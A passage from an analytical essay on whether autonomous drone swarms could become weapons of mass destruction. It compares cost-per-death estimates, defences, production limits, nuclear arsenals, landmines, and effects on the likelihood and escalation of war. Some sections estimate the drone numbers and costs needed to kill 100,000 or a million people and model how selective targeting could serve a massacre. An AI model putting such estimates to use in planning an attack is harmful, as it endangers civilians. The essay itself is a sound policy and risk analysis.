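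The result of this calculation depends mostly on the success rate, which is a guess. The nearest real figures are for Russia's Shahed drones. Between 5 and 66 per cent of them reached a target, and a drone that reaches its target may not kill anyone. If only 5 per cent of small drones killed someone, killing 100,000 people would take two million drones and cost 400 million dollars.

The price of each drone is also uncertain. Russell gave a range of 20 to 50 dollars (Synced, 2017), which would lower Aguirre's cost per death to between 80 and 200 dollars. *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) uses an estimate of 300 dollars for each of the 117 piloted drones that Ukraine sent against Russian bombers, which would raise the cost per death to 1,200 dollars. The minicomputer alone in the Russian drones that flew at Zaporizhzhia costs more than Aguirre's drone, so his figure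 of 100 dollars looks too low for now.

Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 UN study, which put the cost of inflicting one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about 2,000 dollars with conventional weapons, 800 with nuclear, 600 with chemical and one with biological. A swarm looks unremarkable beside these unadjusted figures, but American prices rose about sevenfold between 1969 and 2020, which brings the nuclear figure to about 5,600 in the 2020 dollars Aguirre uses. Casualties also include the injured, and a cost tied to area is a poor guide to the cost per death unless one knows how many people live there. Maas and colleagues consider the study outdated, and conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so.

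Cost probably matters less than it seems from these sums. States that already have nuclear weapons gain little from saving a few hundred dollars per death. For other states, international controls on fissile material are among the main obstacles to building a bomb, and drones can be made without it. A swarm could therefore appeal to a state that had the money for nuclear weapons but no way to make them.

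### Would it be a weapon of mass destruction?

The US government alone uses twenty definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", according to a count reported in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force. Instead of choosing one, Kallenborn identifies three features that set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from others: they can do far more harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation. He argues that armed swarms that move and pick targets by themselves share the first two features. Although these swarms kill by ordinary means, he would classify them as weapons of mass destruction.

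Kallenborn argues, much as Russell does, that a swarm can pass any threshold of deaths if its owner adds enough drones. To show that adding drones is easy, he writes for the Modern War Institute that Intel flew 100 at once in 2016 and 2,018 at once in 2018. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because flying in formation for an audience is much easier than searching a city for people. Kallenborn also says that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and he thinks they would make a poor deterrent because so many defences are possible. Maas and colleagues quote him elsewhere as saying that swarms could match the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though probably not most of the larger nuclear weapons built since.

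Kallenborn thinks a swarm is like a chemical weapon because its software cannot tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. Russell fears instead that the software will select people too well, and that an attacker could have it kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone of one religion. Both could be right, because sorting people by a crude visible trait is easier than working out who is a combatant, and a mass murderer can tolerate a lot of errors. But better software would weaken Kallenborn's comparison to chemical weapons and strengthen Russell's concern.

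Kallenborn thinks that classifying such swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under existing treaties that ban those weapons from the seabed and from orbit. The classification does not help much in judging how many people a swarm could kill, though. The UN's 1946 definition includes future weapons "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb", so one would need to know what a swarm can do before applying it.

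### What the film takes for granted

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, wrote the best-known reply to *Slaughterbots*. The opening, on the site of his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, is in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument. Scharre accepted that the basic technology existed. As Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him, his objection was that the film rests on four assumptions:

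- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nothing can stop the drones;
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He rated these as "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Scharre and Russell disagree less about mass production than one would expect. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said that anyone competent could build a prototype and that the barrier was making such drones in large numbers. He feared that, without a ban, companies would legally mass-produce them until lethal swarms were as easy to get as assault rifles. Events since then partly support both men. Ukraine makes millions of small attack drones a year, which shows that a government will mass-produce them, but it makes them to hit soldiers and vehicles, and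 most still need a pilot. So far, Scharre seems to be right that states do not want them for massacring civilians. Russell could answer that the number of drones a factory makes matters more than their original purpose, since much the same drone can run different software.

The two assumptions about terrorists are weaker. Armed groups use drones, but as of 2020 Kallenborn knew of none that had developed a true swarm, in which the drones coordinate with one another. He reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases. Russia said it stopped all 13 without injuries. The rebels said they destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent evidence of this. The drones did not coordinate in either case.

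Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, warns that non-state groups can now turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons. Scharre, though known as a sceptic, partly agrees. He says in a passage quoted by Mind Matters that nobody can keep crude autonomous drones away from terrorists, just as governments can't stop them from driving cars into crowds. Armed groups may therefore be able to get enough drones for a small attack. An attack on the scale of a nuclear bomb needs hundreds of thousands, and a group would have to get them without anyone noticing.

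Aguirre also thinks smaller states that make or buy such weapons pose a far greater risk of attacks with a thousand or more casualties than terrorists do. Armed groups might get the weapons later, much as weapons from Syria reached Hezbollah. China and Turkey already export drones to regions at war, so small states can buy some types without building a factory. Buying hundreds of thousands would be harder to hide from other governments, which might intervene.

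### Range, warning and walls

A reader's comment under Aguirre's post raises the most concrete doubts about whether a swarm could find enough victims. The commenter was probably Kyle Bogosian. The commenter mentions having written an earlier post, and the EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page lists *On AI Weapons* by a user named kbog. Bogosian also signed a post there against campaigning for a ban.

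In 2020, the commenter said, a 100-dollar drone could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that could fly between one and eight kilometres cost several hundred to several thousand dollars. He also said that drones flying at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to cover a radius of 10 kilometres, and by then phones and social media would have spread the alarm. He added that most people in a city are inside a building or a vehicle at any given moment, and that the rest could take cover until the drones' batteries ran out.

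The first two points are weaker now than when they were made. Small drones in Ukraine hit targets about 20 kilometres away. By Russell's figures, the Kargu-2 can fly at about 145 kilometres an hour, which would cut a half-hour flight to about four minutes. But the Kargu-2 is as big as a dinner plate, and nobody sells such a drone for 100 dollars, so an attacker apparently can't get this range and speed at Aguirre's price.

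The point about shelter still seems strong. Aguirre applies the same success rate to the first drone and the last, but once people are indoors, later drones find fewer victims, so deaths level off while the attacker's costs keep rising. If 100,000 people are within reach before the alarm spreads, a million drones may not kill many more people than 200,000 would. A nuclear explosion also kills people inside buildings, without having to find them first.

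Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative. He thought the commenter was assuming that drones would barely improve while every exposed place got new defences, and that even then people would have to spend heavily and live in fear. That is a fair answer to some of the commenter's other ideas, such as covered pavements and drones that guard busy places. It is a weaker answer to the idea of taking shelter, since cities already have buildings to shelter in. The commenter answered that he did not think the weapons would be so destructive even if nobody prepared for them.

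### How well do defences work?

Scharre called the film's claim that people would be helpless a "farce" and thought chicken wire could stop its drones (Mind Matters). In 2019 he gave Breaking Defense a longer list of defences, including jamming, high-powered microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones. He added that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in these defences.

Jamming now looks like the weakest defense on his list, because an autonomous drone has no link to a pilot that can be jammed. Jammers may still disrupt the signals that drones in a swarm send each other. Interceptor drones have worked better than one might have guessed in 2019, and Ukraine regularly uses them against Shahed drones.

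The Shahed attacks are also the best evidence on whether numbers alone overwhelm a defence. The share of drones that got through was lowest in some very large or deep attacks, whereas it should rise with the size of the attack if defences were running out of ammunition. However, a deep attack also gives the defenders more time. Shaheds are large compared with the film's drones, and Ukraine has spent years building defences against them. A city at peace would have few defences in place, and its police would be very unlikely to stop half of a large swarm in the first hour.

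In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell said he expected people to invent countermeasures against millions of drones, perhaps electromagnetic weapons or clouds of defending drones. On whether these would be enough, he said, "I feel like we don't want to find out." In his article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn imagines an arms race in which states might hang nets everywhere if such drones became common, and attackers would adapt their swarms in response.

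In the Future of Life Institute interview, Kallenborn warns that one drone's mistake may spread through a swarm of 10,000, endangering civilians. This weakness could also help defenders, because a decoy that fools one drone might mislead the rest.

None of this amounts to a test, so the success rate is unknown in both undefended and defended cities. Maas and colleagues note that the US Navy has discussed how to fight "super swarms" of up to a million drones, but no army seems to have published a trial of any defence against even a few thousand small autonomous drones at once. Scharre is probably right that defences can work, but people would have to install them before the attack.

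### Do production limits rule out a global catastrophe?

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe, a larger disaster than the loss of one city, as an event that kills at least a million people across several world regions within minutes to a few years. Under Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues concluded in 2022 that swarms were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near future, mainly because of cost and because nobody could make enough drones.

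They based the second reason on a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that buyers worldwide would purchase more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next ten years. They also noted that companies sold about five million consumer drones in 2020, and accepted that a catastrophe "could come into range" if that whole industry switched to weapons.

The production premise no longer holds. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026, five times as many as the forecast predicted for the whole world over a decade. If Ukraine makes at least two million small attack drones a year, its factories alone could build enough within a year for the swarm Aguirre describes as killing a million people, and enough in about five weeks for the one that kills 100,000. Most of those drones cannot search for people by themselves, so the software and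 small computers are now more likely to be the bottleneck than the airframes.

Several of their other premises have held up better:

- Very small drones still lack the power, range and computing capacity to do much harm far from where they start. Larger ones work, at a price well above Aguirre's.
- An armed group would still struggle to prepare an attack on this scale in secret. This seems safe, even though armed groups have used drones for years.
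- States with nuclear weapons already have better means of killing a million people. The same is not true of the many states without them.
- Somebody would have to deliver the drones. Maas and colleagues say their estimate leaves this out altogether, and it gets harder if the attack has to cover several regions of the world.

The risk researcher Alexey Turchin thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk under certain conditions. Drones would have to become extremely cheap, perhaps less than a dollar each, while defences lagged behind and armies came to treat swarms as strategic weapons. More advanced technologies, such as general AI, would also have to arrive late. Drones currently cost far more than a dollar, and no army is known to plan to use swarms in place of nuclear missiles.

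Their conclusion is therefore probably still right for the next few years, though for different reasons. Making more drones would not by itself overcome the obstacles of delivery, shelter and defence. All three matter less in an attack on a single unprepared city. It looks possible for a state to kill tens of thousands of people in such an attack after a few years of preparation, but matching a modern nuclear warhead would require a success rate that nobody has demonstrated.

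A government also faces fewer obstacles when it attacks people it already controls. It has no border to cross and no air defences to beat, and it can spread the attack over weeks instead of an hour. It could therefore kill very large numbers of people with a success rate far below Aguirre's and with far fewer drones in the air at once. Maas and colleagues mention internal repression and genocide only briefly, as cases that need more research.

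## How do they compare with the weapons states already have?

In one night in March 1945, about 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people, the same number as in Aguirre's example of a swarm attack. A swarm of that size would fail the harm test, because states could already kill that many people at once 80 years ago. But weapons also differ in whom they kill, what they leave behind and who can get them, and some of these differences make autonomous weapons worse.

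Death tolls in the table below are for one attack unless another period is given, and most entries are rough judgements. "Autonomous drones" means large numbers of small drones that pick their own targets. It excludes weapons such as a ship's gun or the radar-hunting Harpy because they threaten few civilians.

| Weapon | Largest plausible death toll | Speed | Selectivity | Damage to places | Ease of getting it | Ease of tracing the attacker | Use in war |
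|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hundreds of thousands from one bomb; hundreds of millions or more from a war | Minutes to hours; famine over years | Almost none | Extreme | Very hard | Easy if it comes by missile | Two bombs, in 1945 |
| Biological | Perhaps millions, if contagious | Days to months | Almost none | Slight | Hard | Hard | Rare |
| Chemical | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | Minutes to days | Low | Mostly temporary | Moderate | Moderate | Occasional, from 1915 to Syria |
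| Landmines | Thousands a year worldwide | Instant, but spread over decades | None among people | Land unusable for years | Very easy | Often hard | Constant |
| Artillery and bombs | About 100,000 in a night of mass bombing | Hours to months | Depends on aim and size | Great | Easy for states | Usually easy | Nearly every war |
| Remotely piloted drones | Tens of thousands over a long campaign | Limited by the number of pilots | High, if the pilot cares | Small | Easy | Moderate | Hundreds of thousands of strikes a year |
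| Autonomous drones | Tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000, in an unprepared city | Possibly within an hour | Whatever the software can recognise | Small | Easy in small numbers | Moderate to hard | Few documented cases |

Nuclear weapons could kill by far the most people. Biological weapons may come second, though their worst-case death toll is a guess, and a contagious agent could spread back to the attacker's own country. Wind can carry a chemical agent away from its target, which limits how many people it kills and how selectively it kills them. If swarms work as well as Aguirre assumes, they rank near chemical weapons. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) also places them there.

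Many states already own some kind of autonomous weapon. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 weapon systems in service able to attack targets without a human operator. Owning a few of these is very different from owning hundreds of thousands of small drones that find and attack people.

Autonomous drones could be hard to trace, because they need no radio link to a pilot and may contain parts that anyone can buy. Disputes over who laid mines can similarly last a long time, because the attacker is absent when they explode. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border in 2025 and Cambodia denied it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The investigative group Bellingcat suggested from satellite images that American aircraft had dropped mines in Iran, and the White House refused to comment (Los Angeles Times' *Global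 land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). But small drones have to take off fairly close to their targets, and an open war often has only one plausible suspect.

### The scale of nuclear weapons

Nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is far below the peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year (Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*).

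The two atomic bombs the United States dropped in 1945 were small by later standards. Maas and colleagues report at least 140,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. *Long-term radiation-related health effects in a unique human population* (2011) gives 90,000 to 120,000 deaths in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki.

For a larger war, the main evidence is past government estimates. Burr (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a secret American study from 1958 of a hypothetical Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons. The attack would have killed an estimated 50 million of 179 million Americans, and the American response would have killed 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days. Three years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a full American attack would kill 108 million Soviet citizens, about half the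 population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also lists expected deaths of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. President Kennedy heard in 1961 that a Soviet surprise attack could kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright (National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014)).

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on war plans at the time, later reported a much higher figure of roughly 600 million deaths, but Burr notes that the document behind it has not turned up. The planners based their estimates on the arsenals and cities of their time, so none of these numbers is a forecast for today. Some estimates were also deliberately incomplete. Officials acknowledged that their 1969 study counted deaths from blast but not from radiation or mass fires.

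After a nuclear war, famine could kill more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields could reach the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide. Xia and colleagues, cited in *Extinction of the human species*, estimate that over two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States.

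Those figures depend on assumptions about soot. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat in such a crisis, uses a case with 150 million tonnes of soot. It describes the number of burning cities, the smoke from each, the share that rises high enough to affect the weather and the size of that effect as uncertain. Nobody can test any of this directly, so researchers rely on climate models. Reisner and colleagues, the best-known critics, predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, includes a case with no nuclear winter because the question is unsettled. If the critics are right, the toll of a Russian-American war would probably be closer to the Cold War estimates, which are still in the hundreds of millions.

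No drone force comes near this. In the 1958 scenario, each Soviet weapon killed about 90,000 Americans on average. If half of all drones killed someone, as Aguirre assumes, it would take 100 million drones to kill 50 million people. Ukraine's factories would need about fifty years to build that many at two million a year, and an attacker would then have to carry them to another continent, a trip a long-range missile makes in about half an hour.

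Drones also carry very little explosive energy. Kallenborn's rough threshold for a weapon of mass destruction is 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade, or about 180 grams. Even 100,000 such drones would carry only 18 tonnes, whereas the Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. A swarm can kill many people with so little explosive only by detonating it very close to each of them. It is very unlikely to start enough fires to darken the sky and ruin harvests in distant countries.

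A swarm might do wider damage indirectly. Maas and colleagues discuss attacks on nuclear power stations, shipping canals and grain-growing regions, and drones that spread chemical or biological agents. They doubt that the attacks on infrastructure would cause a million casualties, and note that such attacks do not seem to require autonomous weapons. With a biological agent, the number of casualties would depend mainly on the agent, which an attacker could also spread from a crop-dusting plane.

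### What landmines teach

Landmines are the oldest weapon in wide use that kills without a human decision at the moment of attack. In 2025, mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, 10 per cent more than the year before (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties. Half of the civilian casualties whose ages were known were children (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026). Of the 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024, 1,945 died.

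These counts include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the harm from mines alone. They also omit unrecorded casualties, and armies may not report their injured soldiers, which would make the civilian share look higher than it is.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) warns that mines can kill civilians decades after soldiers laid them. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. At least 65 countries and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination.

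The yearly total is small compared with the toll of a large war. Ukraine filmed more than a quarter of a million drone strikes on personnel in 2025, most of them probably carried out by human pilots. Removing the human decision can change who a weapon kills, though it does not by itself increase the number of deaths. A mine explodes under a farmer as readily as under a soldier, and farmers are still working the land after the soldiers leave.

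Autonomous weapons can avoid some of the harm that landmines cause. A drone with a camera and suitable software can ignore a child and attack a truck, and most small drones stop being a threat within an hour because their batteries run out. Guards can also switch off a machine that watches a border, which they can't do with an ordinary minefield. South Korea briefly put a sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-A1, on its border with the North, and its autonomous mode was optional.

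In other ways, mobility makes drones more dangerous than mines. People can map a minefield, fence it and walk around it, but a drone can come to them. A pressure mine covers roughly the area of a footprint, while the drones in the earlier example searched 25 square kilometres. A drone with a mistake in its target profile can therefore attack people who would never have stepped on a mine.

Drones don't entirely solve the problem of unexploded weapons either. Two of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode. If 5 per cent of a 200,000-drone swarm failed to explode, clearance teams would have to find 10,000 small explosive charges in one city. Drones can also lay mines. According to The National, the latest Landmine Monitor lists drone-dropped mines among those Ukraine has used.

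### Selectivity helps whoever chooses the targets

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a weapon able to tell targets apart can spare civilians. A drone that attacks only tanks, with a small charge, should kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage on the same tanks. This is a good argument against the barrage but a weaker one for autonomy, because a piloted drone has the same camera and small charge. Autonomy accounts for the lives saved only if no pilot could have flown the mission and the army would otherwise have shelled the area.

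Kallenborn doubts that software can tell military targets from civilian ones. This seems plausible for people and ordinary vehicles, but too broad for radars or warships.

The same ability can also serve a massacre. Suppose a government wants to kill the members of a group that makes up a share $g$ of a city. A weapon that kills at random kills $(1-g)/g$ other people for each member, so with a group of one in ten, nine others die for every intended victim. If drones instead attack a share $d$ of the group and a share $f$ of everyone else, the number of others killed per intended victim falls to

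$$\frac{f(1-g)}{dg}$$

With $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, that is about 0.56, so about 44% of the dead would still be people the government did not mean to kill. That error rate would be unacceptable for an army that tried to obey the law. A government intent on murder might accept it, especially since most of its own supporters and the city's buildings would survive. Bombing the city would kill supporters and destroy buildings, so selective weapons remove a practical reason for restraint.

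It is less clear that the software could recognise members of the group. Religion and politics often don't show on a camera, although clothing, a neighbourhood or a list of faces might serve as a crude substitute. People were also killing selectively long before software existed. In Rwanda in 1994, killers used identity cards and their knowledge of their neighbours to murder hundreds of thousands of people in about 100 days, but this required a great many killers. Autonomous drones might let a few people choose victims as a militia does and kill them at a speed closer to that of bombing.

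Selective software can incriminate the killers who use it. A target profile that describes an ethnic group is written evidence of intent, and investigators might recover it from an unexploded drone, as the experts in Zaporizhzhia recovered code.

### Would states use them more readily?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If that is because nuclear weapons destroy too much to be useful, a weapon that kills people but leaves the city standing would probably be used much more often.

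The history of American war planning partly supports this. Burr writes that presidents and their advisers became strongly averse to using nuclear weapons, and that the huge casualty estimates helped persuade President Nixon to look for smaller options. The Pentagon then tried to divide its war plan into less destructive attacks. Officials thought this would also make its threats "possibly more credible", because carrying them out would do less damage.

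But both superpowers had smaller nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, and neither used those. One likely reason is fear of retaliation, and another is what Burr calls the "nuclear taboo", a stigma against nuclear weapons of any size. Chemical weapons also leave buildings standing, but they carry a stigma too, and states have used them far less than explosives. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 per cent of respondents supported military intervention in Syria, but 63 per cent said they would support it if the government used chemical weapons on civilians.

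Sparing buildings therefore doesn't guarantee that a weapon will be common. It also has to be useful, and its use must not provoke an unusual response. Autonomous drones currently seem to meet both conditions, as do mines for many armies. The latest Landmine Monitor, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times, found new use of antipersonnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve other countries, even though 162 countries belong to the treaty that bans them. States will probably use autonomous weapons more readily than nuclear ones, but the same would be true of almost any conventional weapon.

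Frequent use does not make autonomous weapons more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war that killed 100 million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the average toll would be 100,000 deaths a year. To match that, autonomous weapons would have to cause 100,000 more deaths each year than the shells and piloted drones they replace would have. An autonomous drone that replaces an artillery barrage might even reduce the number of deaths.

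The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the absence of nuclear use since 1945 is little evidence of the true risk. Even if the risk had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of going 81 years without nuclear use.

### What autonomy adds to a piloted drone

An autonomous drone differs from a piloted drone of the same type in how many one person can use, how well it works under jamming, and how fast it reacts.

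Flying Aguirre's 200,000 drones within an hour would take 100,000 pilots. Suppose software does the flying and searching, but a person still has to approve each attack. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one person can approve 120 attacks an hour, so about 1,700 people are enough. Letting the software choose the targets as well would reduce the staff needed by only those 1,700 people.

Most of the reduction in manpower thus comes from automating the flight and the search. A state can easily find 1,700 operators if people are willing, so automating the last step matters more to a small group of plotters. The calculation understates the difficulty of human control, though, because requests would arrive in bursts and 30 seconds is little time to notice that a target is a school bus.

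Let $a$ be the share of drones that lose their link to jamming before the operator has picked a target, and $b$ the share that lose it afterwards. An ordinary piloted drone can complete its attack in $1 - a - b$ of cases. Terminal guidance raises this to $1 - a$. A self-targeting drone can carry on in every case, although it may find nothing or hit the wrong thing.

If $a$ and $b$ are both 30 per cent, the three figures are 40, 70 and 100 per cent. Terminal guidance recovers half of the lost attacks without letting software choose the target. The case for letting it choose is strongest where drones usually lose contact early, as they may on long flights over enemy territory.

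**Speed.** Software can react faster than a person, which is why ships have automatic guns against missiles. This speed may matter in air combat too. Maas and colleagues describe a simulated dogfight in 2020 in which an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot in all five rounds. A simulation leaves out much of what makes real combat difficult, but the result suggests that requiring a human to approve every shot could be a serious handicap against fast aircraft.

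Software can make up for the delay in remote control without choosing the target. In November 2020, assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. According to Maas and colleagues, the gun reportedly used AI to correct for a delay of over a second and a half, so the operator could hit a moving target. A person had still chosen whom to kill. When the target is a person on foot or a parked vehicle, the attacker can usually wait the few seconds that a human decision takes.

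## Do they make war, including nuclear war, more likely?

A weapon that kills few people can still do great harm if it makes wars start more often or spread further. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so even a small rise in the chance of one might outweigh all the direct harm from autonomous weapons. But the evidence for such a rise is thin, and most of it comes from studies of piloted drones.

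### The threshold for using force

Leaders who send soldiers to war tend to lose support when the soldiers die. If machines did the fighting, leaders might attack when they would otherwise negotiate. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force because an attack looks less risky to the state that launches it.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply the argument to autonomous weapons. They generously assume that the weapons comply with military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. They argue that wars would still become more frequent. A strong state could invade a weak one without much protest at home, and states of equal strength would risk more small clashes, some of which could escalate.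 Better weapons would make this worse because they would replace more soldiers. They want states to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. Because this is a position paper with no experiment, it doesn't show how large the effect might be.

Political scientists have a more exact version of the argument. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A expects to gain $p - c_A$ from fighting, so it refuses any share smaller than that. B would rather fight than give A more than $p + c_B$. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share lies between

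$$p - c_A \quad \text{and} \quad p + c_B$$

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, call the settlements that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range, and point out that drones shrink it by lowering the cost of war. Suppose state A has a probability $p = 0.6$ of winning a war against state B, and fighting would cost each the equivalent of 0.2 of what they are disputing. A would accept any share above 0.4, so an offer of 0.5 would prevent war. If A replaces its soldiers with machines and its cost falls to 0.05, it refuses anything below 0.55, and the same offer now leads to war. B could still avoid war by offering 0.6. Lower costs therefore lead to fighting mainly when one state misjudges the other. Otherwise, the better-armed state may get more of what it wants by threatening.

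Walsh and Schulzke also tested whether Americans support an attack more readily when it puts no soldiers at risk. Each participant read a mock news story about al Qaeda camps in Yemen and an American plan to attack them. The stories differed only in the means of attack (drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers) and in the information given about the risk to those involved. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. A survey firm supplied 1,000 participants representative of American adults, and another 1,202 came from an online labour market.

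In the representative group, people who read about paratroopers had 28 per cent lower odds of fully supporting the attack than those who read about drones. In the online group, their odds were 35 to 37 per cent lower. With 28 per cent lower odds, if 40 in 100 readers fully supported the drone strike, about 32 in 100 would fully support sending paratroopers. Participants expected more military casualties from the ground attack but about the same success and civilian deaths from all three attacks, which suggests that the soldiers' safety explains the difference.

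Strikes by crewed aircraft drew about as much public support as drone strikes. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because enemies have shot down so few American pilots in recent wars that the public already regards air attacks as safe. But in a June 2014 poll by CBS and the New York Times, 56 per cent favoured drone strikes on the Islamic State and 43 per cent favoured strikes by crewed aircraft.

Even the modest preference for drones over ground troops may be partly an artefact of how the experiments were designed. Participants may assume that a government chooses drones when a ground attack would be especially dangerous, in which case the two groups are imagining different wars. To remove that clue, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in three further experiments in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told participants that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops.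 Support for the attack then no longer differed between the groups. In the *Prone to Drone* experiments, people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported force more as a result, but it is unclear whether they would still do so if told that the weather had decided the choice.

These studies measure what voters say about a hypothetical strike on terrorists, and leaders may behave differently. The United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and it probably would not have sent soldiers or pilots on all of those missions. But nobody can observe how many strikes it would have made without drones.

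Most of this effect, whatever its size, comes from removing the crew, and remotely piloted drones already do that. Autonomy matters more against enemies who can jam radio links and shoot down crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke noted in 2018 that drones would save the most lives in such wars but were too vulnerable to be of much use in them. Cheap drones that need no radio link may be changing that. A government might send 1,000 of them against a well-defended neighbour even if it would not risk its pilots.

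### When the loss is a machine

A crisis may also be less likely to grow into a war when a country loses machines instead of people. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the missing crew explains such differences. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three it was a similar aircraft whose crew of four died.

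All three teams that had lost a crew recommended retaliatory strikes, and an Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four drone teams recommended strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Seven games is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

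On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about 130 million dollars. Tensions were already high because the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The World (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said that having a crew aboard "would have made a big, big difference". He also said he had called off a strike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead. This fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but it offers limited reassurance because the United States came so close to a strike.

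Restraint of this kind could also invite more attacks. In another of his games, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected no retaliation. The risk of war depends roughly on the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates into war. If drones triple the number of incidents but cut that chance by 75%, the risk falls by 25%. If they only halve the chance, the risk rises by 50%. No study seems to have measured both in the same setting.

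The games also leave out attacks by autonomous weapons, because the machine was always the target. If an autonomous drone mistakenly sank a patrol boat and killed sailors, the other side's leaders would probably react much as the crewed teams did. The state that owned the drone could blame a malfunction, which might give both governments a way to back down. That would work only if the other side believed it, and any state that attacked on purpose could make the same claim.

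### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with autonomous drones programmed to answer fire with somewhat heavier fire. If each reply is $k$ times as strong as the attack it answers, the fighting after $n$ replies is $k^n$ times as intense as the first shot. With $k = 1.2$, it is about 237 times as intense after thirty replies. The two governments would have a month to talk before that point if each reply took a day, but only a minute if each took two seconds.

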